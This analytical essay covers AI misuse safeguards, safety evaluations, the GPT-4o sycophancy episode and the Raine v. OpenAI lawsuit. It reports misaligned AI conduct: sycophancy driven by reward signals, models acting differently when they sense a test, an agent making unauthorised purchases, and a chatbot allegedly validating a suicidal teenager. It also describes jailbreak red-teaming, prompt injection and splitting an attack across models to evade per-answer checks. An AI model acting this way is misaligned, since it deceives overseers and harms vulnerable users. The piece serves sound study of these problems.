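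The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. To test the system, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and got at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

| Measure | Previous generation | Version of January 2026 |
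|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Share of real queries refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, with the previous generation as 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. The first published version added about 23% to the cost of running a model. If the previous generation in this comparison added the same, the new one adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is more than sevenfold when measured against the 0.38% in the first paper, but much smaller against the 0.073% in the table.

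The protection also looks strong. Testers found one serious weakness in the new version in about 198,000 attempts, though a second would have doubled the rate. None found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the main testing programme had found such a method for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the system should slow down a determined attacker but may not stop one.

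The average refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking them. That rate is negligible for most people, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Someone who regularly asks about viruses may therefore get far more refusals than someone who asks for recipes.

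### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that checks millions of conversations can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

- Malicious conversations flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Innocent conversations flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995
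- Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 49,995) = about 1.9%

More than 98 out of every 100 flags are wrong because malicious conversations are rare. There are almost 10,000 innocent conversations for each malicious one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the innocent ones produces far more flags than the malicious ones can.

If the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, it could lose almost 50,000 innocent customers to remove at most 950 malicious ones. Reviewing each flag for two minutes would take staff about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Cutting the error rate to 0.05% would reduce the number of innocent conversations flagged to about 5,000, but only 16% of the flags would be right.

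Whether it is acceptable to flag harmless users depends on what happens after the flag. A student who cannot get an answer about anthrax loses a few minutes, which is acceptable if the same classifier stops one person from making a weapon. An account ban may cut someone off from work they need, so it requires much better evidence.

Suppose also that in 20,000 of the innocent conversations, the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Even a perfect version of this classifier would flag none of them, because it looks only for malicious use. The company could correctly report that it had caught 95% of malicious conversations while knowing nothing about these 20,000. It could build another classifier for bad medical advice, but only if someone decided that this was worth doing. That classifier would probably be harder to build, since recognising a forbidden subject is easier than checking whether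 advice is right for a particular patient.

### Watching accounts

False alarms are more manageable when a company counts flags per user instead of acting on each flagged conversation. To continue the invented example, suppose that a million people have ten conversations each, that 100 of them held all 1,000 malicious conversations, and that the company investigates only users with at least three flags. If the classifier's mistakes fell at random, the company would investigate all 100 malicious users and about 15 innocent ones. About 87% of the users it investigated would be malicious, whereas only 1.9% of individual flags point to a malicious conversation.

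A classifier's mistakes are not random. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and the same innocent question may set off the classifier every time. A human investigator is useful here because they can see that the toxicologist's other conversations are about lecture notes and laboratory safety, whereas another user with the same number of flags has also asked how to avoid the police.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse by studying accounts is a much easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An analyst who studies an account may have hundreds of queries to go on, and can sometimes connect them to an attack that has already taken place, such as a disinformation campaign on social media. They also think the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. When they wrote in 2024, however, AI companies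 had disclosed so little that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked.

The harm may already have happened by the time a company investigates. A banned user can also buy access from an illegal reseller, who provides it through their own accounts, so the company sees the reseller's details and not the customer's. Closing a large reseller's account could cut off many criminals at once, but a reseller who expects this will keep spare accounts.

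### Giving more access to people the company knows

Companies can also check who someone is before giving them access to a powerful model ability, as Shah and colleagues recommend. They could then reduce access for anyone who often triggers the monitoring.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that AI companies should verify users before answering requests that are neither plainly harmless nor plainly harmful. Whether to answer a question about the surface of a virus, for example, depends on who is asking and why. A company that treats everyone alike must either refuse some honest researchers or help some dangerous people. The paper proposes checking facts that are hard to fake, such as a user's affiliation with an institution. A virologist whose university has confirmed her post could then get an answer that an anonymous customer could not.

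Verifying users before giving them access is sensible for a small number of dangerous subjects, but it has drawbacks. Students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions may find it hard to prove that they deserve access. Confirming that someone works at a university establishes their identity but not their intentions. The company also has to collect more personal information, and a verified account becomes more valuable to steal.

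Vetting users doesn't improve the model's answers either. The virologist can receive a confident, false answer as easily as the anonymous customer, and she may be more likely to use it in a laboratory.

### Evidence of real misuse

These safeguards would be hard to justify if there were hardly any malicious users. In 2019 OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but by 2025 AI companies had plenty of evidence of misuse.

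In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that its AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024.

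These are the companies' own accounts, and we cannot work out from a list of cases what share of all harm comes from misuse. But the cases show that some of the harm is serious. The spying campaign is also evidence for having several safeguards. The model's training did not stop it from helping, but Anthropic's investigators noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

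On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI models to search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals originally designed these frameworks for red-teaming. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

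The rise was recent. On 3 November, British officials were still saying that companies had found far more weaknesses in their software but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That may be consistent with the later warning, because attacks could become more common without keeping pace with the number of known weaknesses. The later warning gave no total, so it is better evidence that attacks increased than of how much they increased.

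In its warning, the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot filter the answers or close an account. Better checks on customers could reduce reselling but would do little about open models. The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Updating software, for example, helps protect a hospital whichever AI model the attackers use.

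### Anthropic's pause on releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its classifiers for misuse improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

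Anthropic held back its own models after finding a fault in its classifiers. The pause is stronger evidence that the company takes misuse seriously than a policy document would be, because delaying a product costs revenue and may help competitors. It also shows that a developer can worry about malicious users without leaving all the responsibility with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the risk that someone will use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon as dependent on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

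Amodei's essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that this delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Anthropic therefore made one delay because of malicious users and the other partly because of how the model itself might behave. The company addressed both concerns in this case, but one company's decisions in one month cannot show whether attention to misuse generally crowds out attention to model failure.

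The case for investing in these safeguards is strong where even rare successful misuse could hurt a great many people. A weapons classifier is worth having even if most of its flags are wrong, as long as wrong flags do little harm and the classifier is inexpensive to run. The January 2026 figures suggest that both conditions can be met. The case is weaker for common requests that honest people also make, such as a polite email about an overdue invoice.

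### Context the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known argument that companies expect too much of their models in cases like the invoice. In a phishing email, the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The email itself may look like thousands of legitimate ones, so a developer could be sure that its model would not write phishing emails only if the model refused to write any emails.

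They apply the same reasoning to other kinds of misuse. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology, so developers could only ensure that a model never helped by having it refuse all bioengineering questions. In disinformation, true but misleading posts can do more harm than false ones. Research they cite found a fiftyfold difference in the effect on vaccine hesitancy, so a model that never wrote anything false could still be useful to a propagandist.

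This is why they would put the main defences, such as email scanners, where attackers use the model's output. Educated Guesswork reaches a similar conclusion from the availability of open models. It calls safeguards "modestly effective" for models that run on a company's own computers, but argues that sophisticated users can avoid them by choosing an open model, so society has to concentrate on the effects of misuse.

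Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. Nude images of adults are different because a model cannot verify whether the person pictured has consented. Many developers block all such images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the trade-off is worthwhile because society loses much less from it than it would from a ban on generating emails.

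That trade-off limits the essay's argument more than its title suggests. A model does not need to know a user's purpose if the developer can accept refusing everyone. This is why a classifier suits detailed instructions for making a nerve agent but not emails. Biology is somewhere in between, and a classifier's usefulness there depends on how narrowly the developer can define what to refuse.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, added that people can also misuse planes and medicines, yet regulators still care a great deal about how safely those are made.

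Another commenter criticised the essay's use of marginal risk, the extra danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to measure this before restricting a model. The commenter replied that a small marginal risk doesn't justify doing nothing, because otherwise every new product could be as unsafe as the worst one already available. This is persuasive when the safeguard has few drawbacks. If it causes many wrong refusals, the developer needs to know how much harm it prevents, and marginal risk is the right measure.

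The proposal for verified users accepts that context matters and tries to supply some of it. A company cannot see the web page behind a link, but it can learn whether a customer works for a real marketing firm. *OpenSafeIntent* gives a different reason to work on the model. When a model recognises that it should limit its answer but gives full help anyway, more context would not fix the problem.

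Several readers also objected that a model might do something harmful without anyone asking it to. That harm would come from the model itself, and no email scanner could be expected to deal with it. The objection is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their main argument to misuse. They said the argument applied less strongly to accidents and bias, and they set aside the case of people who rely on flawed models for legal or medical advice.

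Moving defences outside the model also shifts their cost to others. If a chatbot makes fraud cheaper, banks, email providers and customers have to spend more on spotting it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses. They found no legal tool that would make developers pay. They also suspect that people prefer to think of safety as a property of the model partly because it would make liability simple, since a company would be responsible only if its model's safeguards failed.

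Their argument implies that a company that puts most of its work on the model into stopping malicious users may be focusing on the wrong problem. A model often cannot distinguish a fraudster's email from an honest one, but a developer can test whether it gives voters the right information about an election. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an investigation that found high rates of incorrect answers to such questions in most models. They think it makes sense to study the model itself in cases like this, where the user means no harm and the answer is wrong.

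## What safety tests count and what they miss

When developers test a model, they decide what kind of user it will face. In some tests the user wants forbidden help and tries tricks to get it. In others the user is an ordinary person with a question about a rash or a bad week at work. A model can do well with one and badly with the other, so the choice of tests affects which failures a company finds before release.

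### Tests with an attacker

Four common measures make sense only if someone is trying to do harm. One is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = attempts that obtain a forbidden answer ÷ all attempts

A safety test's result depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 15 times has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁵). After 100 tries the chance is 63%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives the number of tries. Attackers who hid instructions in material GPT-6 Astra read while working for someone else succeeded 8.5% of the time across 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

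The refusal rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model declines. Anthropic reports a slightly broader figure, the harmless response rate, which also includes answers that engage with a request without helping anyone do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts this rate at 94.67% for the model alone. On the company's website, where a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) tells the model how to handle such requests, the rate was 99.53%.

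These figures depend on the grader. In one test, the model refused to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded strictly and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might have passed them. A model that refused everything would also have a perfect refusal rate, so Anthropic also reports how often the model refused harmless requests. That rate was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

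Uplift is the help that a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what they could manage without it:

Uplift = attackers' success rate with the model − their success rate without it

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by giving two groups the same task and only one group the model. For weapons, companies rely on substitute tasks and judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon.

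The number of banned accounts is hard to interpret because it can rise when a company gets better investigators, more criminal users or stricter rules. Like Facebook's proactive rate, it leaves out abuse that nobody found.

Tests that include an attacker can also miss one who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. Its testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they succeeded by asking it for innocent-looking pieces and getting a weaker model to supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic's rules allowed each request to Fable 5.1, so a test that grades one answer at a time would not detect a problem. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

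### Tests with an ordinary user

Other measures need no ill intent. To test for sycophancy, for example, a tester can ask the same question twice, as users with opposite opinions:

Sycophancy rate = pairs in which the model sides with both users ÷ all pairs

In the earlier example, a man asked a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A tester could write one version in which he is eager and another in which he has doubts. If the chatbot calls the plan brilliant when he is eager and reckless when he has doubts, it is adopting his opinion. A chatbot that praised the plan both times would pass this test even if the plan were bad, so the tester also needs someone who can judge the plan.

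Emotional reliance is harder to define. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separates healthy use from signs that someone has become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A company can estimate how many users show these signs and grade how the model responds to them. A model may respond well even as the number of dependent users grows.

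Measuring the error rate in ordinary use requires a representative sample of answers, but companies often use an unrepresentative one. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. This is a good way to compare models, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

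A single accuracy score can also hide a change that matters to users. Fable 5.1 answered factual questions more often than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and got more right and more wrong. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. For someone about to mix two medicines, a wrong answer is much worse than "I don't know", and a net score may not penalise wrong answers enough.

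Tests for bias check for stereotypes or unequal treatment. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic uses, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the model is then asked which one struggled with a phone. If it picks the old man, it is relying on a stereotype. Developers can also compare error rates between groups, for instance by checking whether medical advice is worse in Hindi than in English.

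### Ten failures or 100,000

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on 1,000 adversarial prompts, and the model complies with 10 of them (1%). The same model gives harmful advice in 0.1% of 100 million ordinary conversations, or 100,000 of them.

- Forbidden answers in the test: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Harmful replies in ordinary use: 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

The 1% would look good in a report, and the 0.1% would look even better, but it means 100,000 harmful replies.

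The comparison is a little unfair to the attackers, because the ten answers come from a test and the 100,000 from real use. If criminals made 200,000 attempts on the released model, they would get 2,000 forbidden answers. The severity of each failure matters too:

Expected harm = number of conversations × failure rate × average harm per failure

The company should worry more about the attackers if most of the 100,000 replies waste someone's afternoon and one of the 2,000 helps someone make a weapon. If many of the 100,000 tell people to stop taking their medicine, it is much less clear whether the attackers should still worry the company more.

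Harmful replies that occur in only 0.1% of conversations are also easy to miss. If the company tested 1,000 ordinary conversations, it would have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the bad advice. To save effort, developers sensibly test difficult cases, where failures are more common. But the failure rates from these tests do not describe ordinary use, as OpenAI repeatedly points out, so nobody can multiply them by the number of conversations to estimate the harm.

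In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection about mental health, where safety tests rely mainly on small sets of simulated conversations and it is unknown how these relate to the way people really write. They reran four published test sets, and even in this field, one of them tested jailbreaks. They also studied 20,000 real conversations. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in how people judge mental-health chatbots.

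### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models to give answers that score well on several "reward signals", which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

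Before release, the model generally did well in automated tests of its skills and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. Its release process also had no sycophancy test, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems.

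OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just used the same kind of ratings in training. A model that had learned to please people would also get good ratings in the test.

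OpenAI also disclosed that the safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company did test answers about suicide and health. It also had tests for false statements and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block a release.

The admission does not show why OpenAI arranged its tests this way. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) attributes the update's release despite conflicting results to competition for market share. It also gives the contrary view of Nathan Lambert, who considers the episode an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. Either explanation could hold even if no one at OpenAI believed that malicious users cause most harm.

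The missing "deployment evaluations" that OpenAI described were part of its review before release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also understood the phrase that way, and contrasted the missing test with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". The AI Disclosures Project takes the phrase to mean checks after release.

OpenAI acknowledged that its reviews of general behaviour had been less robust and formal than its reviews of the risks it already tracked. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression.

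### Counting people in distress

OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company over their son's suicide, it published estimates of the share of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. Dataconomy (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

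| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows do not add up to a total. The first two rows do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress or responded badly to it. Any service with 800 million users will have many in crisis.

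OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had cut unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65 to 80%, but did not publish the rates before and after. If ChatGPT had responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 people with a bad response each week. If it had responded badly to 1%, the same cut would leave 4,200.

The company did publish scores from automated graders on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the responses, so whether a response counts as an error is sometimes a matter of professional opinion.

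OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. In the tests OpenAI published with the October update, a response passes if the company's policies do not forbid it, so a response can pass and still be useless to a frightened person.

Later tests addressed another weakness, that a message may look harmless on its own but not as part of the whole conversation. OpenAI has said that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across otherwise ordinary messages, so it developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. By September 2026 it was testing GPT-6 Astra with simulated users whose next message depended on the model's last reply. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI had moved emotional reliance from its research programme into its routine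 tests in less than a year and a half.

### What the 2026 system cards cover

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and its table of contents shows roughly how the company divides its attention.

| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour and honesty | 49 |
| Attackers: weapons, hacking, harmful requests and misuse of AI agents | 48 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
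| Bias, political balance and elections | 7 |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | 4 |
| Child safety | 2 |

Page counts are a crude measure, and the categories overlap. The 49 pages on misalignment and honesty cover both false statements that could mislead anyone and the model's willingness to cooperate with misuse. Still, the card gives as much space to how the model itself might misbehave as it does to malicious users, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't test only for malicious users. Bias, elections and mental health get far less space, 11 pages in total.

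OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar mixture, covering jailbreaks and hacking in detail but also teenagers' safety, medical answers and factual errors. One set of tests measured how often the model caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, which can happen even when the user has no bad intentions. The model did office work with ambiguous instructions and many chances to go wrong. With its usual rules about when to ask permission, it caused an unwanted outcome 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

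Both companies publish some unflattering results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its own website while it worked on a fix in training. A business that builds a product on either model without that prompt would not get the same protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a comparison of AI agents. The model's mental-health results were about the same as its predecessor's.

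Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which is a problem for every kind of test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, tools that examine the model's internal activity indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

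### What developers publish about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group of developers than just OpenAI and Anthropic in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They checked these for seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, effects on the environment, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

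Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

- **0:** no evaluation
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- **2:** a concrete result with little about the method
- **3:** enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

The researchers adjusted the scale for environmental and financial costs so that a developer could earn a point for technical details that let others estimate those costs. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

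Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, yet half of the 186 release reports had nothing on it. Of those reports, 125 had nothing on bias and 171, or about 92%, had nothing on moderation labour. No outside source supplied the missing information on moderation labour, because outsiders cannot see whom a company employs or what it pays them.

Reuel and colleagues give an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reports and 2.64 for outside evaluations. For reports published at release, their averages by sector are 0.77 for academia, 0.56 for both industry and non-profits, and 0.36 for government. Academic groups supplied only eight of the 186 models, so the overall average for release reports is about 0.56, not 0.77. The higher figure probably also includes 191 scores from reports that developers published after release, which were usually more detailed.

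The gap between developers and outsiders is partly a result of the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects, so an outsider who never tested for bias does not appear under bias, while a developer who published nothing about it gets a zero. The 61 release reports that did cover bias have an average score of about 2.1 on it. The problem is therefore much more that developers often publish nothing than that they publish poor evaluations.

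The paper also finds that reporting has declined over time, especially on bias and the environment. The average for the environment fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, but by the third quarter of 2025 it had risen to 1.09, the highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the recovery may not last.

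To find out why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people who build, test or govern models, five of whom worked for companies. One company employee said that evaluations often happen only when they help a product gain users, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said that the company played down bias in the current political climate. An academic thought that companies concentrate on toxic content because it could damage their reputations.

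These explanations are about money, law and embarrassment. None depends on blaming malicious users, although a chatbot that produces hate speech for a prankster can embarrass its maker. Ten people found through the researchers' own contacts and further recommendations cannot represent the industry, but their comments fit the reporting pattern well.

The study left out subjects such as biosecurity, so it does not compare misuse testing with other safety testing. The low score for bias would mean something different if companies scored just as low for weapons tests. The study also counts only published tests, and some developers may have run others that they did not publish.

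### Hard to measure, or just unmeasured?

Developers could reply, sometimes correctly, that they neglect some harms because nobody knows how to measure them. What counts as bias depends on the setting, and clinicians disagree about whether many replies to people in distress are appropriate. A company cannot tell from its chat logs alone whether months of conversation with a chatbot make people lonelier. Researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

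Developers stopped reporting environmental costs that they had managed to report a few years earlier, so difficulty does not explain the change. One interviewee said that companies now keep quiet because they don't want to look bad. A company can also count the moderators it pays and state their wages, and Reuel and colleagues list existing standards for judging moderators' working conditions. This weakens their explanation that the gap in reporting on moderation labour is partly due to a lack of reliable methods. OpenAI began adding a sycophancy test to its release process within days of withdrawing the sycophantic update, which suggests that a harm can go unmeasured simply because nobody has made testing for it part of that process.

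Harms that involve an attacker can be just as hard to measure. Anthropic tested whether a safeguard-free version of the model behind Fable 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, and it scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive but still published it.

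Attack tests have the advantage that success is often easy to check. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI attacker gets 400 calls to the model and tries to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files. A program then checks whether the files are encrypted. Engineers can repeat this test with little effort after every change, but a program can't check as simply whether advice about a marriage was good.

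For plainly dangerous advice, though, a company could copy Facebook's method of estimating prevalence and have reviewers read a random sample of conversations. In the invented example, where 0.1% of ordinary conversations contain harmful advice, a sample of 100,000 would include about 100 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. At two minutes per conversation, one person could read the whole sample in about two years. The company would have to protect users' privacy and hire reviewers who know medicine or law, but the cost would be small for a business with hundreds of millions of users.

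## Cases in which the user's blame is disputed

A company can describe harm in general terms in a policy document, but after a death or a scandal it has to explain a specific harm. When the parents of a dead teenager sued OpenAI, the company answered that he had misused ChatGPT. When people used Grok to undress strangers in photographs, xAI and its owner threatened to punish them. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic had no malicious user to blame. The three questions about the bank fraud apply to each case: would the harm still have happened without ill intent, with a better-behaved model, or under different incentives?

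### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the lawsuit, he was telling it about suicidal thoughts by December 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

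In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT treated their son's death as inevitable and offered to help him write a note to them. Davies (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* that their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also accuses ChatGPT of talking their son out of telling them how he felt.

Much of the family's case is about what OpenAI could have known. They say its moderation classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that their son was 16. Even so, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. The Raines contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books.

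Counting flags per account, as a company might do to find fraudsters, would have picked out Adam Raine. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI could already detect his distress but had not arranged for anyone or anything to act on it.

The Raines also blame ChatGPT's design and the rush to release GPT-4o. They say ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and sycophancy made their son dependent on it, and that by March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present its new model, and that this compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

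This argument has two weaknesses. First, to show that GPT-4o was sycophantic, the Raines quote OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the update of late April 2025, which came out two weeks after Adam Raine died. The model may well have flattered him too, but the evidence for that is in his own conversations. Second, GPT-4o launched almost eleven months before his death. A rushed week of testing could explain why OpenAI missed a fault in May 2024, but not why the fault was still there the following April.

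OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT" and said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions in order to get around the warnings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports, and that at his age he needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT.

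In the passage that drew the most anger, OpenAI attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The longer quotation in Futurism shows that the passage begins with a condition, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event. Defence lawyers commonly list every argument they might need later, including ones that are hard to reconcile. The passage is therefore poor evidence of what people at OpenAI believe about the death, though the company did choose to file it.

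OpenAI also complained that the family had quoted selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said that the chats needed more context and that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. Three weeks later, it reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

The more than 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working at least some of the time, but they are compatible with the family's account, in which ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. On the day the family sued, OpenAI said that some safeguards might not kick in during longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. A safeguard that weakens in long conversations gives the least protection to the people who depend on the chatbot most. Adam Raine eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT, according to his parents.

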